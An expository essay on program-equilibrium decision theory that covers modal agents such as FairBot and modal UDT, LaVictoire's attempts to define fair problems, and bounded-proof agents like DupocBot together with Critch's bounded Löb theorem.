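An agent that always does a succeeds in universe 1, and an agent that never does a succeeds in universe 2, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both. The reason is the same as why PA cannot prove that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent and defects against another. If PA were inconsistent, the theory would take the same action in both universes, because outcomes appear in its definition only inside boxes. Getting the good outcome in both would require PA to prove that the two actions differ. PA would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is sound.

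If a is cooperation and the good outcome is the opponent's cooperation, universe 1 is the problem of facing FairBot, because its rule is FairBot's formula, □p. Universe 2 is the problem of facing the agent with the formula □¬p, which cooperates with opponents that provably defect against it. Both opponents are modal agents of rank 0, and the proof applies to any modal agent that plays against them.

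| Agent | Payoff against FairBot (□p) | Payoff against the □¬p agent |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 5 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 |

The highest possible payoffs against these opponents are 3 and 5, and no modal agent gets both. The optimality theorem therefore doesn't extend to modal opponents, even those of rank 0.

The program that exploits JustBot by cooperating only with the exact text of FairBot gets both payoffs. PA proves both of its moves by comparing texts, so FairBot and the □¬p agent both cooperate with it. However, the program defects against a FairBot written in another language, and both then earn 1.

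### Does a stronger predictor help?

The predictors in the two universes use only PA, so an agent might be able to succeed in both if the predictors were stronger. In the comments on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a reader pointed out that the original proof fails if the predictors use PA+100, because PA+100 proves the consistency of PA. The reader proposed that an agent could then succeed in both universes by taking one action if a proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The reader also suggested a generalisation to N actions, each rewarded in one of N universes. If each predictor uses PA+M, some decision theory should succeed in all N universes exactly when M is at least N−1.

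For modal decision theories, this proposal seems mistaken, because a small change repairs the original proof. Suppose both predictors use PA+M. If PA+M is inconsistent, it proves everything, so both universes give the good outcome whatever the agent does. PA can verify this. A modal decision theory can refer to a universe only through its outcomes, so it cannot distinguish the two universes in this case and takes the same action in both. If PA+M proved that the theory does a in universe 1 and does not do a in universe 2, PA+M would prove its own consistency. So no value of M is large enough.

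Modal UDT can also choose badly when the payoff depends on a prediction and it has a proof about the consequences of every action. Fallenstein's example has a safe button, which always pays $5, and a risky button, which pays $10, or nothing if PA proves that the agent will not press it. If PA is sound, any agent that presses the risky button gets $10. But modal UDT presses the safe one. Let r mean that modal UDT presses the risky button.

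1. Suppose PA proves r → □¬r. Then PA proves that pressing the risky button yields nothing.
2. PA also proves that the safe button yields $5, so the search stops there at the latest. Modal UDT could press the risky button only after finding a proof that it pays $10 or $5.
3. Together with line 1, such a proof would let PA prove ¬r. So if PA proves r → □¬r, then r → □¬r is true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves r → □¬r.
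5. If modal UDT pressed the risky button, PA would have proved that it doesn't. A sound PA proves no such thing, so modal UDT presses the safe button.

PA proves that modal UDT would get nothing if it pressed the risky button, but this is true only trivially, because modal UDT never presses it. Fallenstein considered the example more troubling than an evil problem, where an agent that pressed the other button would still get nothing. Here it seems clear that modal UDT would have got $10 by pressing the risky button.

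One possible repair is to strengthen modal UDT's theory after each failed search. This "escalating" version moves through PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, so later searches can use the fact that earlier ones failed. LaVictoire conjectured that it would do well against a predictor that uses a stronger theory than any the agent uses. The predictor would always be right, and the agent would choose the action with the best outcome given that the predictor foresees it.

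*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives counterexamples to both parts. In one problem, the strong predictor fails to prove what the agent will do. In another, the agent can take a guaranteed 5 or an action that yields either 10 or nothing, depending on the prediction. To prove that the second action yields 10, the agent's first search would need to prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, but the theory it uses is too weak to do so. The agent therefore takes the 5, while an agent that always takes the other action gets 10.

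### Is "agent simulates predictor" fair?

Most real predictors have limited time as well as limited axioms. The game "agent simulates predictor" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* writes it as a few lines of code. The predictor P returns 1 if it predicts that the agent A will take only the opaque box, and P then fills that box with $1,000,000.

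A powerful agent can run the predictor and find out whether the opaque box is full. Either way, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the agent seems to have a good reason to take both. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it may be able to follow this simple argument. If it does, it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler agent that always takes only the opaque box is easy to predict and gets $1,000,000.

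According to Wei Dai, the philosopher Gary Drescher designed the game to capture part of what happens in bargaining. Suppose a person and a powerful agent each name a number from 0 to 10. Each receives the number they named in dollars if the two numbers total 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. If the person expects the agent to predict their number and give the best reply, the person can name 9. The agent foresees this and names 1, so its ability to predict has cost it money.

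A participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that the game "agent simulates predictor" is unfair. An ordinary Newcomb predictor responds only to the agent's decision, however the agent reaches it. In "agent simulates predictor", two agents that both take only the opaque box can get different amounts, because the predictor can follow one agent's reasoning and not the other's. By this argument, the game rewards simple algorithms. The participant compared it to games in which players have a reason to remove anyone who is too clever, which is unfair but part of life.

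Slepnev agreed that the game "doesn't seem 'fair' in spirit". He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games with a sequence of moves, programs with access to a device that decides which programs halt, and formulas of provability logic. He considered the three basically equivalent, and "Agent simulates predictor" didn't translate into any of them. He hadn't found a class of fair problems for ordinary programs and considered this an open question.

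The provability version of Newcomb's problem is a fairly similar case. A predictor that uses only PA leaves the box empty for modal UDT, even when modal UDT has much stronger axioms. But the strength of an agent's axioms differs from its computing time, since FairBot and modal UDT can search through infinitely many proofs.

Another commenter thought that a different formal notion of fairness could include the game. Suppose the agent and the predictor play it many times, with enough computing power in later rounds to work out what happened in all the earlier ones. If the predictor is a logical inductor and the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor eventually learns that policy from the agent's record, whatever the agent's source code. The long-run payoff then depends only on the policy. This doesn't help in a single round, where the predictor has no record to learn from.

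Dai objected to defining fairness so as to exclude the game. He thought a problem was fair if it captured some aspect of a real problem, as this one does. A class of fair problems might help in stating the technical properties of a particular decision theory, but the only other purpose he could see was to justify not solving certain problems, and he didn't think that made sense for a problem that looked solvable. He preferred to look for the theory with the best trade-offs across the problems that people or their AI systems can expect to face. The other participant replied that defining classes of fair problems had been productive, because trying to do well on different classes had led to different decision theories.

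Dai also argued that a good solution should exist. Suppose one decision theory does well on problems like "agent simulates predictor" and badly on others, while a second theory does the reverse. An agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the appropriate theory. This procedure is itself a decision theory, and it would do well on both kinds of problem.

The two universes of LaVictoire and Herreshoff show that such a combination isn't always possible. A simple theory succeeds in each universe, but no modal decision theory can switch between the two theories in a way that PA can prove. A program that recognises the universes by their source code can do so. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent may face a practical version of the same obstacle, since the predictor has to foresee both the result of the switch and the action that follows. If the agent needs more computation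 to work out which problem it faces than the predictor can follow, the predictor may leave the box empty even though the agent ends up taking only that box.

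## What happens when some opponents do read source code?

A tournament open to arbitrary programs may include some that read source code, and these can change how modal agents behave. Two FairBots with the same formula can make different moves against such an opponent. A third program can then respond to that difference without reading either FairBot's source code.

### Two FairBots with different text

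Suppose one author writes FairBot in BASIC and another writes it in Lisp. Both programs have the formula □p, so each cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. A third program, KeyBot, cooperates if its opponent's source code exactly matches that of the BASIC FairBot, and otherwise defects.

1. PA proves that KeyBot cooperates with the BASIC FairBot, since this only requires comparing two texts. The BASIC FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so both earn 3.
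2. PA also proves that KeyBot defects against the Lisp FairBot. A sound PA does not prove the opposite as well, so the Lisp FairBot defects and both earn 1.

The two FairBots are not behaviourally equivalent, because the 2014 definition covers every opponent, including KeyBot. PA proves that the BASIC FairBot cooperates with KeyBot, and that the Lisp FairBot does so only if PA is inconsistent. If PA also proved that the two FairBots make the same move against KeyBot, it would prove its own inconsistency, which a sound PA cannot do.

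The result of a match between two modal agents depends only on their formulas (Theorem 4.7), so every modal agent treats the two FairBots alike. Theorem 4.8, by which modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, does not apply to this pair.

JustBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with a stored copy of FairBot, in this case the BASIC one.

| Program | Its move against KeyBot | KeyBot's move | Its payoff |
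|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC FairBot | C | C | 3 |
| Lisp FairBot | D | D | 1 |
| JustBot | C | D | 0 |

JustBot is behaviourally equivalent to the BASIC FairBot, although JustBot has a different formula and KeyBot can exploit it. The Lisp FairBot has the same formula as the BASIC FairBot but is not behaviourally equivalent to it. So behavioural equivalence does not match the ordinary idea of programs that differ only in wording.

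This happens because FairBot responds to how its opponent treats FairBot's own text. JustBot and the BASIC FairBot both respond to how the opponent treats the BASIC text, while the Lisp FairBot responds to how the opponent treats the Lisp text. Even if the only change to FairBot is an added comment, some opponent can make the two versions behave differently. Removing the need for quining would not change this. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* proposed tournament software that gives each program its own code as an input, which makes quining unnecessary, but a FairBot in that tournament would still respond to how its opponent treats that particular code.

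### BlueEyedBot and MetaBlueEyedBot

KeyBot favours a single program, while BlueEyedBot favours a whole group. LaVictoire, posting as orthonormal, described BlueEyedBot in *orthonormal's shortform*. It tries to cooperate by proof only with agents that have blue eyes. A second program, MetaBlueEyedBot, does so only with agents that predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot.

LaVictoire described the two bots in words. We can turn them into agents that search for proofs in PA by letting "blue eyes" mean that a program's source code contains a certain comment.

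- BlueEyedBot cooperates if its opponent's code contains the comment and PA proves that the opponent cooperates with BlueEyedBot.
- MetaBlueEyedBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with MetaBlueEyedBot and also proves that the opponent cooperates with BlueEyedBot.

A program without the comment has brown eyes. The table gives the payoff to the program at the left of each row.

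| Program | Against BlueEyedBot | Against MetaBlueEyedBot |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-eyed FairBot | 3 | 3 |
| Brown-eyed FairBot | 1 | 1 |
| Blue-eyed CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| Brown-eyed CooperateBot | 0 | 3 |

BlueEyedBot and the blue-eyed FairBot each cooperate if the other provably does, so they cooperate by Löb's theorem. BlueEyedBot provably defects against the brown-eyed FairBot, which therefore defects too. MetaBlueEyedBot looks at how each FairBot plays against BlueEyedBot, so it cooperates with the blue-eyed FairBot and defects against the brown-eyed one.

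The two CooperateBots always make the same move, but BlueEyedBot cooperates with only one of them, so BlueEyedBot is not behavioural. MetaBlueEyedBot cooperates with both. It defects against only those brown-eyed programs that don't provably cooperate with BlueEyedBot. Since BlueEyedBot always defects against brown-eyed programs, they have to let it exploit them to get MetaBlueEyedBot's cooperation.

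A MetaBlueEyedBot whose code lacks the comment fails its own test. BlueEyedBot defects against it, and it defects against BlueEyedBot in return. Two copies of this brown-eyed version therefore defect against each other.

### A behavioural agent that is not modal

MetaBlueEyedBot is a behavioural agent, even though it favours blue-eyed FairBots. If two opponents are behaviourally equivalent, PA proves that they make the same move against MetaBlueEyedBot and the same move against BlueEyedBot. By the substitution lemma, they provably get the same response from MetaBlueEyedBot. Barasz and colleagues prove Theorem 4.8 in the same way. Their proof requires the opponent's moves against the helpers to appear in a modal formula, but it does not use the fact that the helpers are modal agents.

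But MetaBlueEyedBot is not a modal agent. The two FairBots have the same formula, so by Theorem 4.7 a modal agent would make the same move against both. Modal agents are therefore only some of the behavioural agents.

MetaBlueEyedBot follows the formula □p ∧ □q, where q means that the opponent cooperates with BlueEyedBot. It fails to be a modal agent only because a modal agent's helpers must also be modal, and BlueEyedBot is not. If q referred to DefectBot instead, the same formula would give a modal agent of rank 1. The proof of Theorem 4.7 needs helpers to be modal because it works up through the ranks and assumes that matches against helpers also depend only on formulas. BlueEyedBot violates this assumption because its matches depend on comments.

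Being behavioural is therefore not enough to make an agent fair. An author who wants to favour programs with a certain comment can write an agent that responds only to how others act towards a helper program, and have the helper read the source code.

A stricter test would count two programs as equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every modal agent, and would require a fair agent to treat equivalent programs alike. The two FairBots are equivalent in this sense, so MetaBlueEyedBot fails. Modal agents pass, because their moves depend only on how opponents play against them and their helpers, all of which are modal.

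But the stricter test also rejects some reasonable programs. A FairBot that searches for proofs in set theory is not a modal agent, because set theory proves every true modal formula without variables, and no fully modalized formula can pick out exactly the true ones. An opponent that cooperates only with the exact text of this FairBot defects against every modal agent, so the stricter test treats it as equivalent to DefectBot. The set-theory FairBot cooperates with this opponent and defects against DefectBot, as a FairBot should, so it fails the test.

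### LaVictoire's test cases

LaVictoire wanted a definition of fairness that would cover more than modal combat, and he had found none in the literature. He started with a *fair environment*, a function that takes the players' actions and returns their payoffs. An example is the payoff table of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives the same payoffs for the same moves no matter who makes them.

A problem can be unfair even in a fair environment, because the other players may still respond to source code. The Prisoner's Dilemma against BlueEyedBot, for example, uses the usual payoff table. LaVictoire listed cases that a definition of a fair problem should classify correctly.

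| Problem | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, or with 1% random noise | Fair |
| A version in which the predictor fills the opaque box if the player consciously endorses taking only that box, whatever the player actually does | Unfair |
| A Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that respond to each other's predicted actions, both in this game and in other fair problems | Fair |
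| A Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that respond to each other's predicted actions in unfair problems | Unfair |

Noise affects all players in the same way, so it does not make Newcomb's problem unfair. If the predictor fills or empties the box wrongly 1% of the time, a player who takes only the opaque box averages $990,000 and a player who takes both boxes averages $11,000.

The second case separates what a player endorses from what it does. In LaVictoire's example, a player misunderstands the instructions and takes an action it does not endorse. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a predictor could instead predict what the player would *say* if asked which choice it endorses. Answering a question is an action, and a game that rewards particular answers is a fair environment, so this predictor would probably count as fair under the third rule.

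PrudentBot is LaVictoire's example for the third case. The rule seems to admit TrollBot too, since TrollBot responds only to a program's predicted move against DefectBot, which is a fair opponent. MetaBlueEyedBot falls under the fourth case, which LaVictoire added because an agent could otherwise "smuggle in unfairness from other dilemmas".

### The proposed definitions

LaVictoire then offered some tentative definitions that use probabilities instead of proofs. Barasz and colleagues had listed probabilistic reasoning as an open problem, noting that it lets agents randomise, which brings in all the complexities of bargaining.

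- A *fair environment* F takes the actions of N players and returns their payoffs, possibly with some randomness.
- An *agent* receives a fair environment and the list of players, including itself. It returns a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each action available to it.
- A *fair agent* is one whose mixed strategy depends only on a finite number of its own probability estimates. Each estimate concerns the outcome when certain agents play in a fair environment. The agents can include third parties who are not playing in the original game, but these must be fair agents themselves.
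- A *fair problem* is a fair environment with one designated player, in which all the other players are fair agents.

PrudentBot's rule fits this pattern if we replace its two proof searches with two probability estimates, one about the current match and one about a Prisoner's Dilemma between its opponent and DefectBot. The formal definition refers to payoffs instead of moves, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma we can infer both moves from the payoffs.

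The designated player does not have to be fair. This is sensible because the definition is meant to classify the problem, and people may want to know how CliqueBot or BlueEyedBot does on a fair problem.

LaVictoire suspected that each fair environment might also need a default action. An agent has to return a strategy for each of infinitely many fair environments. Without a default, defining such an agent might require the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them.

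He used randomness because he thought, by analogy with reflective oracles, that the agents' strategies should then have a unique fixed point, though he said he might be wrong or might need to restrict the environments further. He does seem to need a further restriction. Suppose each of two agents cooperates with the probability it assigns to the other's cooperation. If their estimates are accurate, both cooperate with the same probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Randomising resolves the match between the copier and its reverser, but a match between two copiers still has infinitely many possible results. Modal combat gets a single result by putting the opponent's move inside a box.

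### Bias in the probability estimates

LaVictoire called his account of the probability estimates "grossly underspecified" because an author could write BlueEyedBot into the part of the agent that produces them. For example, suppose an agent cooperates if it estimates that its opponent is more than 90% likely to cooperate. If its estimate is 99% for blue-eyed programs and 1% for all others, its strategy depends only on its estimates, as the definition requires, but it cooperates with exactly the blue-eyed programs.

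Requiring accurate estimates would be only a partial repair. It would catch the agent when it meets a brown-eyed CooperateBot, which the agent wrongly expects to defect. It would not catch the agent when it meets either FairBot, because the agent makes those estimates correct by acting on them. The agent cooperates with the blue-eyed FairBot, and PA can prove this from the agent's code, so that FairBot cooperates as predicted. The agent defects against the brown-eyed FairBot, which finds no proof of cooperation and defects, also as predicted.

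A careful author could exploit this by giving the agent accurate estimates for programs with fixed moves and using eye colour only when either prediction would come true. Checking the agent's accuracy would not then expose the bias. Choosing between several self-fulfilling predictions would require a further rule.

Modal combat has such a rule built in. Every modal agent's formula refers to provability in PA, so its programmer has no estimates to adjust. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate with each other whatever comments their source code contains.

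The same gap affects "agent simulates predictor", the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor responds only to its estimate of what the agent will do, so the problem is fair on a literal reading of LaVictoire's definition. If the definition required accurate estimates, the problem might be unfair, because a weak predictor can be wrong about an agent whose reasoning it cannot follow.

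### Fair agents defined by other fair agents

The definition of a fair agent also refers to other fair agents, which could lead to an infinite regress. LaVictoire suggested preventing the regress as modal combat does, by requiring third parties to be simpler than the agent that consults them. One measure of an agent's complexity is the largest number of environments it can reason about when making a decision. DefectBot considers none, FairBot considers one and PrudentBot considers two.

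He worried that this rule would exclude interesting agents that are well defined. For example, let X cooperate if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with Y, and let Y cooperate if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with X. Each would have to be simpler than the other, so the rule excludes both, even though neither reacts to the wording of its opponent's source code. Their matches with each other, with their own copies and with FairBot also all have definite results. In the row of worlds from earlier, every move in these matches is a boxed statement about another of the moves. These statements are all true at world 0, so they stay true at every later world, and everyone cooperates.

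LaVictoire was also unsure whether requiring third parties to be fair would keep out every version of MetaBlueEyedBot. It does exclude the original, because BlueEyedBot is not a fair agent. For modal agents, Theorem 4.7 shows that the corresponding requirement is enough. The general definition has at least two gaps:

- An agent with biased probability estimates may count as fair, and other fair agents could then consult it as a third party. MetaBlueEyedBot could use such an agent in place of BlueEyedBot.
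- The requirement covers only third parties outside the original game. In a game with three players, one of which is BlueEyedBot, another player could respond to how the third treats BlueEyedBot and still count as a fair agent. If BlueEyedBot is the designated player, the whole problem can count as fair.

### Reasons that neither code nor behaviour reveals

Another argument on LessWrong was about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split $10. If the other accepts, they split the money that way, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. According to the argument, an agent that follows logical decision theory, the approach in which Arbital defines fair problem classes, might accept $1 from a rock with "I demand $9" written on it, since refusing will not change the rock. But it might refuse the same offer from a player who demands $9 in the hope that the agent will give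 in.

One participant argued that playing against this agent is not a fair problem, because the proposer's payoff depends on its algorithm as well as its demand. Another replied that, in that case, the agent should not count as fair either, and proposed admitting an agent only if playing against it is an admissible problem. LaVictoire's definition links agents and problems in a similar way.

By LaVictoire's standard, whether the agent is fair seems to depend on how it tells the rock from the player. A rock demands $9 even from someone who always refuses, while a sensible player would ask such a person for less, or at least gain nothing by asking for $9. If the agent responds to its predictions about games like this, it resembles PrudentBot, which learns about its opponent from the opponent's match against DefectBot. If it responds only to the fact that the player reasons, it resembles the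 predictor who rewards conscious endorsement.

The first participant added that nobody could profit by deliberately building a rock. If someone built one because rocks do well in this game, it would earn slightly less than $5 on average. The agent could ensure this by accepting the $9 demand slightly less than five times in nine.

A natural rock and a deliberately built one can have the same text written on them, with the same demand for everyone. An agent that treats them differently is responding to where the rock came from, so its response is neither extensional nor intensional. This cannot happen in a program game where each program receives only the other's source code, because identical texts are then identical inputs.

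### Should an agent prepare only for fair problems?

One commenter told LaVictoire that he seemed to be trying to define "unfair" as "evil". BlueEyedBot resembles a prejudiced person, but LaVictoire's definition does not match morality very well. It seems to count TrollBot as fair, though TrollBot rewards programs for cooperating with a defector, and it counts CliqueBot as unfair, though CliqueBot only cooperates with its copies. If the commenter meant "evil" in drnickbone's technical sense, "unfair" and "evil" differ even more, because an evil problem gives the same outcome to every agent that takes the same action.

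Another reply questioned the purpose of the definition. The commenter argued that an agent has to work out what situation it might be in, and need not accept a situation just because a thought experiment stipulates it. The commenter described this reasoning in terms of the Solomonoff prior, which assigns a starting probability to each possible world according to how short a program can generate it. Announcing a thought experiment does not change those probabilities. The commenter concluded that an agent should prepare for observations in general, giving more weight to those it cares about more, without singling out the fair ones.

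Suppose an author enters FairBot in a tournament where some opponents are BlueEyedBots and the rest are modal agents. Adding the blue-eyes comment raises FairBot's payoff from 1 to 3 against each BlueEyedBot and doesn't change its payoff against the modal agents, which ignore comments. If the tournament also contains BrownEyedBots, which cooperate only with programs that lack the comment, the author should add it only if BlueEyedBots outnumber BrownEyedBots. Calling both bots unfair doesn't help the author choose, because the choice depends on how common each one is.

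The reply is a weaker objection to using fairness to state what a theorem covers. Barasz and colleagues can guarantee that a program's wording makes no difference in its matches with modal agents, but this guarantee can't extend to every opponent, since KeyBot gives two FairBots different payoffs.

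## Can a program with limited time ignore how its opponent is written?

Modal agents ignore how their opponents are written, but they rely on searches through infinitely many proofs. A practical program has to stop searching and choose a move, so it can't be fully indifferent to its opponent's source code unless it ignores the opponent completely.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Now suppose that a program X halts on every input and that its move depends only on the function its opponent computes. Whether X cooperates with a program is then a property of what that program computes, and running X decides it. By Rice's theorem,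 either all programs have this property or none do, so X must make the same move against every program.

Suppose X cooperates with a program Y and defects against a program W. Someone can use quining to write a program Z that first runs X on Z's own source code. Z then behaves exactly like W if X cooperates and like Y if X defects.

1. If X cooperates with Z, then Z computes the same function as W. X defects against W, so it must defect against Z too.
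2. If X defects against Z, then Z computes the same function as Y. X cooperates with Y, so it must cooperate with Z too.

Both cases are contradictory, so X cannot treat any two programs differently.

The same proof works under the weaker requirement that X respond only to what PA can prove about its opponent's behaviour, as modal agents do. X's run on Z takes finitely many steps, so PA can check the run and prove that Z behaves like W, or like Y. This makes Z behaviourally equivalent to one of them in the 2014 paper's sense. A program that always halts can therefore be a behavioural agent only if it makes the same move against everyone.

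However, if X has to return a move only against programs that always halt, it could, for example, run its opponent against DefectBot and copy the resulting move. This X ignores differences in comments and programming language. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that for every X that ignores such differences, and each halting opponent Y, there is a finite list of inputs such that X treats Y like any other halting program that gives the same outputs on those inputs. X therefore cannot respond to a fact about all of its opponent's moves, such as whether the opponent cooperates with everyone.

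However, X may run forever if its opponent does. If X must halt on every input, the earlier proof applies again, because Z always halts if X, Y and W always do. The 1959 theorem therefore doesn't help entrants in a tournament where every program must halt on every input.

If the list of entrants is finite, X can contain a table that gives one move for each entrant's source code and assigns the same move to entrants that behave alike. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because Z need not be on the list. But someone has to work out which entrants behave alike, and no general method exists for doing so. The table also fails, as CliqueBot does, as soon as an author adds a comment to an entry.

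### Proofs of at most k characters

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study two programs that stop searching at a fixed length.

- DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof, in at most k characters, that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects.
- CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof, in at most k characters, that its opponent defects against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

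DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on its proof search, and it is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is. CupodBot, by contrast, never defects against a cooperator if the proof system is sound.

The limit can decide the result even against a trivial opponent. CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot when k is 10, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. When k is a billion, which Critch and colleagues compare to about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

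A limit on proof length guarantees that the search ends, but not that it ends soon. The simplest version checks every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 10²⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, so no computer could finish the search even for k = 100. A program can save time by trying likely proofs first, and the order doesn't affect the result as long as the program would eventually check every string. Two copies of DupocBot that start with the proof of their mutual cooperation would stop almost at once.

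Defection is harder to speed up, because DupocBot has to rule out every proof before it defects. A program that gives up after a fixed *time* might also miss a short proof that comes late in its search order. Its move would then depend on how well its opponent's code suits its search method, so it would probably be more sensitive to how that code is written. Critch and colleagues recognise a trade-off between fast verification and tolerance for different ways of writing a program. They conjecture that two DupocBots could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave open how much the two could differ.

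### A padded CooperateBot

Adding irrelevant computation to a program can change how DupocBot treats it without changing the program's moves. Suppose PaddedBot ignores its opponent's source code, runs DupocBot with a particular k on its own source code, and returns the opposite of DupocBot's move.

1. Suppose there is a proof, in at most k characters, that PaddedBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot would find it and cooperate, so PaddedBot would defect. The proof system would have proved something false.
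2. If the proof system is sound, there is no such proof. DupocBot therefore defects against PaddedBot.
3. PaddedBot returns the opposite move, so it cooperates with everyone.

PaddedBot is CooperateBot preceded by a long computation that always has the same result. The table assumes that k is large enough for the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

| Program | Its move against everyone | FairBot's move | DupocBot's move | Its payoff from DupocBot |
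|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | 3 |
| PaddedBot | C | C | D | 0 |

PA proves that PaddedBot always cooperates, by checking each string in DupocBot's search. That proof is longer than k characters, but FairBot has no limit on proof length and finds it. A DupocBot with a large enough limit finds it too, though someone can write another PaddedBot to defeat the larger limit.

The padding has to be hard to reason about, not just slow. A program that counts to a trillion before cooperating takes a long time to run, but a short proof shows that the counting ends.

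A program's length alone can also keep a bounded search from finding a proof that it cooperates. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a sentence about a program must name the program, and the name grows with the program's code. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so a program with enough unused code has no proof of cooperation of k symbols or fewer, even if it obviously cooperates.

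Padding helps defectors against CupodBot. A padded DefectBot can pass its own code to CupodBot and return the opposite of CupodBot's move. By the same reasoning, CupodBot finds no proof and cooperates, so the padded program defects against everyone. It earns 5 against CupodBot, while a plain DefectBot earns only 1 when k is large.

Critch and colleagues regard DupocBot's response to obscure code as a useful incentive, because it rewards cooperation that is "legible", meaning easy to verify, and does not reward "spaghetti code". Legibility depends on how a program is written, so DupocBot is an intensional opponent. But it is much less arbitrary than CliqueBot, because an author can make a cooperative program legible without knowing DupocBot's source code, and rewriting a defector's code never gets DupocBot to cooperate with it.

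### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Padding can stop DupocBot from recognising a cooperator, but two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other when k is large enough. Each copy needs a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty what the copies would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and both would defect.

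Löb's theorem gives this result for proofs of unlimited length, but its usual proof doesn't track how long those proofs are. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version that does. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows with k. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

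The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough to leave room for reasoning about proofs. If a statement has a proof of k characters, the system can also prove that this proof exists, in at most E(k) characters. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E(c · lg k) for every constant c, where lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, or about the number of digits needed to write k in binary. Critch argues that E(k) can be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed system, so any limit that grows faster than lg k would be enough.

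The proof follows the usual one and adds a second limit, g(k), which grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

1. The diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. The system can verify that this proof exists in at most E(g(k)) characters. Putting the two proofs together gives a proof of p(k), which fits within f(k) characters when k is large.
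3. By assumption, p(k) is then true. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. This is what ψ(k) states, so the system has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
4. The system proved this once for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds about lg k characters, because the proof has to write out k. Since g(k) grows faster than lg k, the proof of ψ(k) eventually fits within g(k) characters.
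5. By line 3, p(k) is true for all large k, and the system can prove this too.

Let p(k) be the statement that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The theorem then implies that they cooperate for every sufficiently large k.

As with unlimited proofs, reversing the rule reverses the result. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems nicer because it never exploits anyone. Critch and colleagues also use such programs to model institutions that can read each other's rules. They advise an institution with a policy like CupodBot's to switch to one like DupocBot's before it reveals its inner workings.

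### How much effort a longer opponent requires

A result about exact copies is no more robust than CliqueBot, so Critch also proves a theorem about programs written in different ways. It covers *G-fair* agents, which search through longer proofs when their opponent's code is longer. If the opponent's code has ℓ characters, the function G sets the extra proof length to G(ℓ). An agent with parameter k is G-fair if the proof system proves that the agent cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that the opponent cooperates with the agent.

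The exact conditions for cooperation are:

- E(c · lg k) grows more slowly than k, for every constant c.
- f is a function that grows faster than E(c · lg k), for every c, but more slowly than k.
- G is an increasing function with G(ℓ) > 6 · f(2^ℓ).

For any two G-fair agents A and B, there is then a threshold r such that they cooperate whenever both their parameters are above r, even if the parameters differ.

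The 2^ℓ comes from the need to write down the opponent's parameter. A program with parameter n has to contain n in its code, which takes about lg n characters, so a program of ℓ characters cannot have a parameter much above 2^ℓ. An agent with a fixed limit of a million characters could not write out an opponent's parameter that has two million digits. The extra G(ℓ) characters leave room for the parameter.

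If E(k) is proportional to k, we can choose f(k) = (lg k)², which gives f(2^ℓ) = ℓ², so an allowance of 7ℓ² characters is enough. For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, the agent searches proofs of up to k plus 7 million characters. The plain DupocBot has no allowance, so it doesn't meet these conditions. Critch and colleagues nevertheless rely on this theorem when they describe DupocBot as cooperating with a "very broad class" of opponents. That claim is better supported for a DupocBot with an allowance.

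"Fair" here refers to reciprocity, as in FairBot's name. The definition specifies when an agent must cooperate but never requires it to defect, so CooperateBot is G-fair. CliqueBot is not, because it defects against CooperateBot.

The theorem restores much of the indifference to syntax that modal agents have. A FairBot in BASIC and a FairBot in Lisp cooperate, whatever comments they contain, if both are G-fair and have large enough parameters. But the threshold r depends on the two agents. G-fairness only requires that the system can prove the agent's rule, and this proof can have any length. Writing a FairBot obscurely makes the proof longer and so may raise the threshold. Although a large enough parameter exists for any two ways of writing a G-fair agent, no single parameter is large enough for all of them.

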